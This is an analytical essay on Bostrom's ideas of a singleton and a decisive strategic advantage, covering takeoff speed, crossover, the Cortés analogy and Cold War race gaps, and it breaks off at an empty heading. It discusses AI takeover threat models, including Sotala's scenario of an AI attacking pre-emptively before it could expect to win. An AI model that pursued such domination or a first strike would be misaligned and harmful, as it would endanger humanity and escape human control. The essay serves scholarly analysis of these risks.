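# Singleton and decisive strategic advantage as premises of early AI governance analysis

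## Where the two ideas came from and what they were used for

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of its early literature starts from a scenario in which a single group builds a machine far more capable than any human and thereby gains enough power to run the world. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A group could in principle have a decisive strategic advantage without ever creating a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought both terms into use, about a decade apart, and he did not at first use "singleton" for the winner of a race to build AI.

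### The vocabulary

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess is not superintelligent, because it cannot run a laboratory or negotiate a treaty. A *project* is any group building advanced AI, whether a company, a state programme or an international body. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It might be fast (hours to weeks), moderate, or slow (years to decades), and much of the argument about world domination depends on its speed.

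The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the *intelligence explosion*, a rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential, described the same process for an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer. Someone enhances the upload until it can work out for itself how to become more intelligent. Each successor is then better at designing the next. Bostrom thought that if this happened suddenly, one upload might reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at their existing level.

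*Crossover* is the point after which most of the effort improving a system comes from the system itself. Before it, progress depends mainly on human researchers and outside technology, much of which a rival can also hire or buy. After it, the project has an internal source of improvement that gets better with use. People who worry about one project leaving the rest behind therefore tend to care about which project reaches crossover first, and by how much.

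### A cure for competition

"Singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Bostrom borrowed the term in the 2002 paper, while he was in Yale's philosophy department, and introduced it only near the end of an appendix about evolution.

Bostrom argued, roughly, that minds running on computers can copy themselves almost at once, so a population of them could evolve far faster than human beings do. Competition would favour the minds that spent nothing on unproductive activities, and much of what people value, such as play, may turn out to be unproductive. A society could protect its less efficient members by taxing the others, but any society that didn't would grow faster and eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that the only way to steer such an evolution might be to have one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he called a singleton.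 The singleton's purpose in this argument is to stop a race, and the argument doesn't involve anyone winning one.

The paper does describe the race-winner some pages earlier, without the name, in a passage that already contains most of the later scenario. Bostrom lists futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves very little of what would have been desirable, and in one of them a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. If the machine arrives suddenly and is strong enough to take over, the world afterwards may reflect only the peculiar values of the machine's owners or designers.

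Bostrom (2005) connected the two ideas in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note published in a philosophy journal in 2006. He wrote that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to prevent others from catching up, and that a singleton would be a plausible result. He also considered other forms a singleton could take, including a democratic world republic and a world in which all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values and so acted as one. Each kind of singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

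Bostrom's note contains a tension that the governance literature inherited. Among the evils a singleton might prevent, he listed a state, an elite or an individual gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Yet he added that the privileged group might then form a singleton of its own. A singleton could therefore protect against such a seizure of power, if people set it up fairly beforehand, or it could result from one. Bostrom also acknowledged that a bad singleton, unlike a bad state, has no neighbours that can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a better example.

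### The part that nanotechnology played

The note names two fields in which the breakthrough might come: artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, the use of very small machines to build objects with atomic precision. Nanotechnology has since dropped out of most discussions, but in the early 2000s it was considered at least as important as AI. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed sudden causes of human extinction in rough order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

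Nanotechnology also provided an early worked example of a leading project with rivals close behind. Bostrom imagined a laboratory that had just built an "assembler", a device that could make a large range of structures atom by atom, including self-replicating robots able to destroy the biosphere. Most of the research leading up to it had been published, so laboratories elsewhere would soon have assemblers too. He proposed that states restrict the technology until defences existed, pressing reluctant countries to join and using force if all persuasion failed. He did not suppose that the first laboratory would take over the world.

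This response is quite different from the one the AI scenario later prompted, probably because the technologies differ. A superintelligence might design a better version of itself and then outthink the other laboratories, which an assembler does not do. It might also produce the nanotechnology, since Bostrom expected an enhanced mind to be able to invent new technologies rapidly. On that view, AI was the more fundamental source of advantage, and nanotechnology was one of the things a project could develop with it.

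### Oxford and the book

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 as a small group to study large questions about civilisation, with funding for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the main source for its history, an insider's account that Sandberg describes as neither unbiased nor complete. In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. Much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI risk was more a topic of conversation than a research programme.

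In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but according to Sandberg, the chapter on AI got out of hand. It grew into a research project and then into a separate book. An early manuscript circulated among participants at the institute's first AI conference in January 2011, and the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

The result was Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, whose main concern is whether people could set up the starting conditions of an intelligence explosion so as to survive it. The book reached far beyond philosophy. The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study of the research's impact, gives sales of more than 250,000 copies and credits the book with drawing political scientists and economists into a subject that had belonged mainly to computer science. (An impact case study is a document in which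 a university makes the best case for its own work, but the sales figure is not in much doubt.)

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings the two ideas together. Katja Grace's online reading group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives its question as whether a single AI project will get to "dictate the future". Bostrom splits this into whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. The split is useful because the answers depend on different things. The first depends on how far ahead the leading project gets, which in turn depends on the speed of takeoff and how easily ideas leak to competitors. The second depends on what the winner wants and what risks it is willing to run.

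Governance became a separate field at the institute a few years later. Researchers there had come to think that even if AI safety were completely solved technically, people might not use the solution. According to Sandberg, Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, though the University of Oxford dates the research centre to 2018. Dafoe published the program's first research agenda in 2018. The program grew into the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after several years of conflict with the philosophy faculty that housed it.

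### The scenario and its questions

In the scenario, several projects are trying to build AI of human level and beyond. One goes through takeoff before the others, perhaps because it was a few months ahead when its system began to do most of the work of improving itself. By the time the next project reaches that point, the first has a superintelligence, which gives it better science, strategy and weapons than the rest of the world has. It uses these to stop its rivals from catching up. From then on, the important decisions about the future rest with the project, with whoever controls the project, or with the superintelligence if nobody controls it.

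If control of one organisation amounts to control of the world, its ownership and chain of command affect how everyone is governed. The people who build the system may not be the people who decide what it is for, and Grace's summary of chapter 5 separates the two groups. Engineers might answer to a board, a founder or a ministry. Bostrom also expected that a large state that saw an intelligence explosion coming might want to monitor the leading projects or take one over.

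A related problem is how to hold the project to its commitments. Ordinary companies keep their promises partly because courts, competitors and governments can hurt them if they don't. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from any of these, so a commitment meant to last has to be made beforehand, in a form the project cannot simply drop. Dafoe later called part of this problem "constitution design". The windfall clause, a proposal by researchers at the governance centre for sharing the benefits of advanced AI widely, takes up an economic idea from *Superintelligence*, according to the University of Oxford's case study.

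The race also affects safety. If the first project to finish gets nearly everything, a careful project that comes second gains very little from its care. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this situation mathematically. In Sandberg's summary, it shows how winner-takes-all conditions might push developers towards haste. This harm comes before anyone has won, and it can occur even if the prize isn't real, as long as the competitors believe in it.

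Bostrom was less sure that a singleton would form than his critics sometimes suggest. In the 2005 note he called it an open question whether one ever would, and gave his own opinion as "more likely true than not". That judgement covered the whole future of Earth-originating life and every possible route to a singleton, so nothing very definite follows from it about AI projects. *Superintelligence* presents a single winner as a serious possibility, but also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which several actors hold comparable power. That chapter raises different worries, including that an intelligence explosion would leave most agents in Malthusian conditions, where numbers grow until the majority have barely enough to live on. There was also dissent from the start. Grace observed that few people believed one project would dictate the future, and her post included the AI researcher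 Paul Christiano's argument that new technologies usually spread and that anyone expecting otherwise must explain why AI is unusual.

The claim that early AI governance "assumed" a single winner covers a range of attitudes. Some researchers may have expected one, while others treated it as the case to prepare for because the stakes were so high. Either attitude is enough to determine which questions researchers in a young field ask.

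### What it is for a question to depend on a premise

A research question depends on a premise if, were the premise false, the question would have no answer or its answer wouldn't matter much. Suppose six friends at a party ask which of them should stay sober to drive. They are assuming that they will all go home in one car. If they are taking the train instead, they have no driver to choose. They still have to decide who pays, but for six train tickets instead of petrol. The question of how to get everyone home safely is worth asking either way.

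The question of who should control the one project that wins seems to depend on the premise that a single project will win. The question of how to stop developers from cutting corners seems to depend on it less, though the severity of that problem may well depend on how much the winner stands to gain. A question can still be worth studying when its premise is in doubt. If there is a fair chance that one project will gain a decisive advantage, it makes sense for some people to work on who should control it.

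## What counts as a singleton and as a decisive strategic advantage

A singleton is a kind of world order, while a decisive strategic advantage is a position that one actor holds, so either can exist without the other. A company could have the advantage for a year and not use it, leaving the world with some two hundred governments. Every state might also form a singleton by joining a federation by treaty, even if none had ever been able to conquer the others.

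### The two powers of a singleton

In *Singleton and programming*, a mailing-list reply written four years before his paper on existential risks, Bostrom (1998) said he was still looking for a really good definition of "singleton". He was sure that a singleton need not have a single mind. He thought the idea had more to do with "global efficiency", but did not specify what the world would be efficient at.

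Under the definition Bostrom settled on in 2005, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A world dictatorship is the simplest example of a singleton, provided that the dictator is secure. A ruler whose generals could depose him can't prevent internal threats, however much tax he collects. A democratic world republic can also qualify, because elections replace its government through the republic's own procedures and don't threaten the republic itself. The republic would not qualify if a province could secede and arm itself against the central government.

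A dominant AI counts as a singleton if nothing else can endanger it or thwart its plans. Bostrom added that the people living under it might hardly notice it, since it could guarantee security and leave nearly everything else alone. In the discussion below Grace's reading guide, the commenter diegocaleiro suggested that even an agency able only to hold back evolutionary competition would be singleton enough. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure what a singleton with such a limited capacity would mean. On the 2005 wording, Christiano seems to be right, because such an agency could not raise taxes or redraw borders, while Bostrom's unobtrusive AI could if it had a reason to.

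A self-enforcing moral code is a less obvious example of a singleton. Suppose some merchants agree to offer better terms to anyone who keeps the agreement, which includes offering those terms to others who keep it. Once enough merchants have joined, staying out costs money, and eventually everyone joins. Bostrom thought a moral code might spread across the world in this way if people could monitor one another well enough. If the code also prescribed enough to make the whole of world society act in a coordinated, goal-directed way, he would call the result a singleton, even though it has no ruler or headquarters.

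He also extended the word "agency" to cover the convergence of values, which is probably the weakest of his examples. Two people who each care only about their own survival have the same values in one sense but may still fight over the last seat in a lifeboat, so the shared values would have to concern how the world as a whole should go. Even then, agreement would not restrain someone who later changed their mind. A converged world would need some way of dealing with dissenters, which would make it much like the moral code.

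Today's United Nations has neither power. It cannot tax the world's citizens or move a border on its own authority, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto measures against itself. A government of the whole Earth would come closer, but Bostrom would not count it if there were independent space colonies close enough to affect Earth. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. A singleton that settled other planets would therefore risk creating rivals. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggested that it might give its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. It might also postpone most colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable.

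In the same paper Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be a monolith", and he included a stable alliance of leading powers among the possible forms. A singleton could contain many independent agents with different aims, as a liberal state does. It need not be permanent either. Even an agency able to prevent any threat to its existence could dissolve itself, or lose that ability when somebody invents something new. Bostrom said in 2005 that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough, but this is a prediction about some singletons and not part of the definition.

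### The case for one, and the case against

By 2014 Bostrom was emphasizing what a singleton could do. Grace gives the definition in *Superintelligence* as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. In a coordination problem, each party acts sensibly for itself, but all end up worse off than if they could make an agreement and hold one another to it.

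Bostrom listed four problems that might matter for humanity's future. Arms races waste resources even when they don't end in war. A race to colonise space could, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, use up much of what the colonists were racing for. The other two were the extreme inequality that would follow if one group seized power, and evolutionary competition, the concern that gave rise to the term "singleton".

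The 2004 paper has the fullest version of that argument. Bostrom described two ways in which competition might go wrong while technology kept improving. In one, uploads outsource more and more of their mental work to specialised modules until a rich and complicated economy contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, the workers remain conscious but have time only for drudgery. He concluded that preventing such competitors from arising wouldn't work, partly because some people alive today would happily give up leisure if it let them multiply. The remaining option was to change the conditions of competition, for instance by taxing the outsourcers and subsidising everyone else. The policy would have to cover the whole world, for the reason he had given in 2002.

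The argument is conditional. Bostrom said there was no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads to such outcomes by default. He also considered a scenario in which rival coalitions fight a long war and the winners form an alliance that keeps all its members safe, using technology that makes their commitments permanent. He called that alliance a kind of singleton as well.

If the concept of a singleton is broad enough to include any arrangement that reliably solves the world's coordination problems, then the claim that only a singleton can solve them is close to true by definition. The argument may well show that the world needs to coordinate on some matters, but it gives little support to any particular way of doing so, least of all to rule by whoever wins a race.

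Bostrom's main concern about a singleton was that a bad one would have no neighbours to correct it, since "all the eggs are in one basket". Some singletons would also need extra layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force against powerful opponents could do great harm, as could trying to prevent one. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies to make up for the lack of outside examples and competitors. That would help a well-meaning singleton avoid stagnation, but an oppressive one would have no reason to do it. Bostrom ended the 2004 paper by warning that creating a singleton could reduce certain risks while raising the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

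One response to such mixed considerations is to keep the option of a singleton open. Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn later included "conditional stabilization" in a paper on what people should want from policy towards superintelligence. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, describes this as the ability to establish a singleton, or a regime of intensive global surveillance, if needed. But an institution able to create a singleton at short notice would already be very powerful.

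The *singleton hypothesis* is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Whether that would be good is a separate question. Bostrom argued for the hypothesis mainly from a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions. He expected better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make a singleton more likely, but thought cryptography might hinder one that relied on strong central control. He also thought a catastrophe might speed its formation, as the two world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

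The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of sovereign states has risen a good deal since 1945 as empires broke up, and many of the earlier mergers happened because the groups had a common enemy, which a unified world would lack. Bostrom answered in the 2004 paper that passing trends in international affairs are a poor guide to the distant future, since new technologies may change the basic conditions of politics. That is fair, but it also weakens any argument from past integration. The hypothesis also sets no date, so it would not be refuted if the world stayed multipolar for another thousand years.

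### A position relative to the opposition

Grace cites page 78 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The advantages don't have to be technological, so money, soldiers, secrecy and allies all count. Because the domination has to be complete, the definition excludes an actor who could defeat most of the world but not the last two nuclear powers.

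Whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else can do. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. So nobody can tell from an AI system's abilities alone whether its owner has the advantage. A superintelligence might give its owner the advantage if it were the only one in the world, but might not if there were five others. An actor can also lose the advantage while its technology improves, if its rivals' technology improves faster.

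The 2014 wording doesn't specify how likely success must be before the advantages are "sufficient". Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN proposed a stricter test in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the English version of a 2018 paper. Takahashi defined a decisive strategic advantage as having "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents".

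Chess illustrates the difference between the two definitions. A grandmaster will beat a beginner practically every time, and so has an advantage sufficient for winning in the ordinary sense. But the grandmaster fails Takahashi's test, because there is almost certainly some sequence of moves that would let the beginner avoid losing if he could find it. The definitions also differ when each of two rivals could destroy the other by striking first. On a loose reading of the 2014 definition, both might hold a decisive strategic advantage at once, but neither does under Takahashi's definition, because the opponent's first strike is one of the possible moves.

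Takahashi argued that a slight edge in intelligence would not meet his standard. To stay ahead, an agent must predict what the others will do, and the computation needed for many such problems grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables. If looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power would see only three steps further, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources. Takahashi therefore thought that one agent would need computing power orders of magnitude greater than any other's. But he allowed that an agent that gained a temporary, nearly decisive lead by chance might turn it into a lasting one before the others caught up.

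The calculation applies to a leader that has to keep outguessing opponents who are free to act. It applies less if the leader can disarm them at the outset, because they would then have few moves left to predict. The looser definition is probably more useful for governance, because a project with a 90% chance of taking over the world would fail Takahashi's test, but most people would still want to know who controlled it.

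### Leads that fall short of it

A technical lead may be worth very little in a conflict. Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who would probably have gained nothing by hoarding the invention to seize power alone, because writing is useful mainly when other people can read. Even so, writing could reasonably have looked like a good candidate for such a bid.

Market dominance is different again. As Grace pointed out, the copies of an AI program might together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control them. The company that sold them would be rich, but its customers would be using the program for their own ends, often against each other. A dominant company also operates under some government's laws. In the same discussion Christiano thought it much more likely that such a firm would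 have its assets confiscated than that it would start seizing the world's resources. (Whether economic weight alone could ever suffice, as in the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", therefore depends partly on whether the owner can protect it.)

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set many of the rules that others follow. Other states can still refuse, though they face consequences, and they keep their own armies. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is the most common example of something more than hegemony, but whether it qualifies is disputed.

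Kaj Sotala, who studied AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, thought the focus on world domination left out too much, because an AI could destroy civilisation and itself without ever dominating the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) defined a *major strategic advantage* as enough superiority, in technology or anything else, to threaten human society with a catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with ten million deaths or more. In the book chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he argued that the AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent, because a few crucial capabilities would be enough and these could appear anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. His candidates included biological warfare, cyberwarfare and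 social manipulation.

Sotala also gave a reason why an AI might act before it could expect to win. Suppose two AI systems could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. An AI with poor chances now might then attack anyway because it expects its chances to get worse, and the attack could kill hundreds of millions of people even if it failed.

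Several actors can have a major strategic advantage at the same time, but only one can achieve complete world domination. Sotala observed that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with merely human intelligence, so the large nuclear powers presumably already have a major strategic advantage by his definition. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore not yet evidence that one project could rule the world.

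### Cortés and Pizarro

In the discussion on Grace's page, Joshua Fox offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec empire in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in 1532. Each had a few hundred men against an empire of millions, and Fox argued that two such conquests showed the outcome wasn't a fluke. Neither man could have dominated the world, so each had at most an advantage over one empire, but the cases may still show what having a decisive strategic advantage is like.

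The usual objection is that the few hundred men had local allies. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), called the story that Cortés and a mere 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire a "blatant falsehood". Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs, joined Cortés. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* puts its contribution at about 10,000 to 20,000 warriors, alongside roughly 500 Spaniards. Pizarro also found local allies. His men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of some forty thousand nearby, took an enormous ransom for him and then executed him. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how they then benefited from the empire's internal conflicts as they marched to its capital, Cuzco.

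The role of disease is harder to assess. In the standard account, which PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* follows, smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and killed its ruler, Huayna Capac, and a civil war over the succession followed. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions whether smallpox killed him. Historians have also disagreed about the epidemic of 1520 in Mexico. Francis Brooks described it as a mild attack with some deaths and little further effect. McCaa called this view revisionist and set out to examine it in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994). Other historians give technology the main role. Camilla Townsend's essay "Burying the White Gods" argues that the Spanish had a technological advantage large enough to ensure their victory.

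None of this automatically disqualifies the example, because immunity to a disease and skill at finding allies are both advantages. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argued some years later in the same discussion that an AI trying to take over the world would also have human help, and that the takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which had the AI as its adviser. But without the Tlaxcalans, Cortés had only 500 men far from home, and an advantage that consists mostly of allies belongs to the alliance as long as the allies are free to leave.

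Inferring the advantage from the victory is also risky, since reckless gambles sometimes succeed. Two victories make luck a less likely explanation, though Pizarro came a decade after Cortés and could learn from him. By Takahashi's test the Spaniards clearly had no decisive advantage, because Atahualpa could have kept his distance and sent in the army. By Bostrom's looser definition they may have had one at the regional scale, though it is hard to say when they acquired it. The conquests show that a small group can come to rule a large population without first being stronger than that whole population combined.

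### The four combinations

An actor might gain a decisive strategic advantage but, out of scruple or caution, not use it before others catch up. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI might shift power between states, treats it as implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage in turn without any of them using it to entrench their influence. The definitions allow either outcome, so this is a judgement about motives.

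| | A singleton forms | No singleton forms |
|---|---|---|
| One actor first gains a decisive strategic advantage | The leader uses its lead to stop everyone else from catching up, and becomes the top decision-making agency or installs one. | The leader holds back, or hesitates for too long, and its rivals catch up. |
| No actor first gains a decisive strategic advantage | States form a world republic or a binding alliance by agreement, or a self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone. | Several powers remain independent and none can dominate the rest, as in the world today. |

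## Would one project pull far enough ahead?

In chapter 4 and the opening pages of chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought that an AI system of about human level would probably be easy to improve, and that progress would speed up once the system did most of the improving itself. He also thought that the leading project in an important technology is typically months or years ahead of the next, and that a follower who fell too far behind might be unable to catch up in the ordinary ways. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the rest, and most critics have concentrated on one or two.

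### How hard the next improvement is

Bostrom wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If a project doubles its effort while the system becomes twice as hard to improve, progress continues at the same speed. The equation is true by definition, and Bostrom called it merely qualitative, since nobody has settled how to measure intelligence or design effort. It is useful mainly because it lets people argue about effort and resistance separately.

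The easiest improvements usually come first, so recalcitrance rises. Bostrom thought it might be low around human level, because a system might get there while lacking things that are easy to supply. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. It might be roughly human in overall ability, then surpass that level after a few weeks of reading the Library of Congress. Another system might run on an ordinary PC, so a million dollars would buy it thousands of times more hardware. Or programmers might lack one key idea for years, then find that it takes the machine past human level. He called unused resources of this kind an "overhang".

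He also borrowed an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are very close together, though people think of them as far apart. An AI that climbed this scale steadily would seem stupid for a long time and might then cross the whole human range in about a month. This may well explain why people would be surprised, but it is no reason to expect that only one project would be crossing the range at the time.

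Some of these overhangs are now less plausible than others. Developers train language models on much of the public internet from the start, so a model approaching human level has already been trained on most of the text it could learn from. Training the leading models also takes some of the world's largest computers, and nobody can cheaply multiply that computing power by a thousand. Bostrom had allowed for expensive hardware, which was one of his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff. The missing idea is harder to rule out because nobody knows which ideas remain undiscovered.

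In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued against expecting a sudden jump. His argument was roughly that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at speeding up research, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. People will use the earlier AI because it is worth money, so the world will already be changing fast when the better one arrives. He specifically predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years. The takeoff he described is "slow" only compared with one that takes days or weeks, and a good part of it might count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

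The historical record supports Christiano here. Bostrom conceded that no change of this size has ever happened in hours or even years, but he argued, in effect, that steady progress in one part of a system can produce a jump in the whole. Suppose an AI has a set of specialised problem-solvers and a general reasoner. The general reasoner adds nothing while its answers are worse than the specialised solvers' answers, but once they are better, the whole system starts improving at the general reasoner's pace, with no extra effort from anyone. That could happen, but it would take the world by surprise only if nobody had found a profitable use for the reasoner while it was still second best, and products that are half as good at a tenth of the price usually find buyers.

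### Who does the improving

The effort on a system comes from the system itself, from the project's staff, and from whatever work by the rest of the world the project can use. In Bostrom's notation, a system is past crossover once

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

Suppose beyond this point the system devotes all its intelligence, *I*, to improving itself, and recalcitrance stays constant at *k*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially.

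Growth is faster in Bostrom's other example. He assumed that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, and that a constant outside effort, *c*, had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. At crossover the system's effort equals the outside effort, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The first doubling after crossover takes 7.5 months and the second takes less than five. Capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At 18 months the formula gives infinity, so physical limits would have intervened by then.

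In the steeper of the two examples, a second project following the same curve one month behind would have reached about 25 times the crossover level when the leader reached a thousand times that level. In the exponential example, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple, though the absolute gap widens. The value of a lead therefore depends on the growth rate at the time. A six-month lead means 26% more capability if capability doubles every 18 months, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month.

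None of this shows that a single project could reach crossover alone. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to chapter 4 in the same reading group as Grace's guide to chapter 5, accepts that people will put more effort into a promising project, but notes that effort on projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the whole world as a source of useful work. For one project to do so, either the growth in effort or the position of crossover would have to be unusual, and the chapter gives too few numbers to tell whether either is. Grace similarly argued that before crossover, when most of a system's improvement still comes from outside, the outside world is presumably improving about as fast.

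In his contribution to Grace's page, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The commenter diegocaleiro thought this too demanding, because a project need only surpass some crucial part of the world, such as its armies. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. His calculation is persuasive for a small company but less so for larger projects, because one that spends a hundred billion dollars would need only about a 100-fold increase.

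The same disagreement was central to Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate on a shared blog. Hanson, an economist, described an imaginary company, UberTool, that expects its tools to improve until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the appearance of animal or human brains. He thought an AI able to redesign itself might qualify.

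The underlying disagreement was about what makes a system capable. Hanson thought it was mostly many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, which no single group invents all of and which groups buy or copy from one another. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might matter more, and that a self-improving AI could find further ones without the rest of the economy. In a passage Grace quotes, Hanson recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

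The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is a fairly good counterexample to Hanson's remark, since most leading language models came to use it. But it gives Yudkowsky's side little support. Google's competitors read the paper and built on it, so the design did not give Google a lasting lead.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a "system" of Bostrom's kind at all. He pointed out that AI research consists of many tasks, which developers can automate with many separate tools. AI would then speed up AI research across an industry, without requiring one agent that improves itself. The results could reach the public as a large collection of services, each for a limited purpose. On this view, an intelligence explosion might happen with no single project at its centre.

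A company could still automate its research with its own collection of tools and keep the results to itself, much like UberTool. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that if AI systems could fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly become faster and faster, even with fixed hardware. That conclusion does not require a single self-improving agent, so Drexler's argument is stronger against the prospect of one machine pulling far ahead than against the prospect of one company doing so.

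### Six technology races

To estimate how far ahead a leading project might be, Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies of military or symbolic importance. These included intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and MIRVs, systems that let one missile carry several warheads to different targets.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
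| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

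Bostrom described the gaps as very approximate, and two of them depend heavily on what counts as catching up. The figure for the fusion bomb fits the Soviet test of 1955, in which fusion supplied most of the power. The Soviet test of 1953 involved some fusion, and using it instead would reduce the gap to about nine months. The figure for human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit with Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight. John Glenn, the first American to orbit, went up ten months after Gagarin. Using the 1953 test and Glenn's flight would cut the median of the six gaps from 20 months to less than ten.

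The original median is a little misleading because no gap was close to it. Three gaps were four months or less, and three were three years or more. All six come from one rivalry between the same two countries, and several involved closely related rockets, so they are not really independent cases. Even if they were, finding no gap shorter than three weeks among six would be compatible with such gaps making up nearly 40% of all races, at the usual 95% confidence level.

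The sample of six Cold War races does show that determined rivals who spy on each other can still be months or years apart. That is helpful if takeoff lasts a few days, since two projects would then have to finish extraordinarily close together to go through it at once. Bostrom concluded that this was highly unlikely in a fast takeoff and that several projects would probably go through a slow one together. He said a moderate takeoff "could easily go either way", so there it matters a good deal whether leads are usually three months or thirty. Six Cold War races can't settle that, and the leads between AI developers since 2023 are closer evidence.

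If finishing times vary at random, the gap between the first two projects also tends to be smaller when more projects compete. Bostrom acknowledged this in a note, but said that the expected gap shrinks very slowly as competitors join, and that usually only a handful of serious competitors pursue any particular technological goal. For example, only a few firms develop the next generation of graphics cards.

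### When followers can no longer copy

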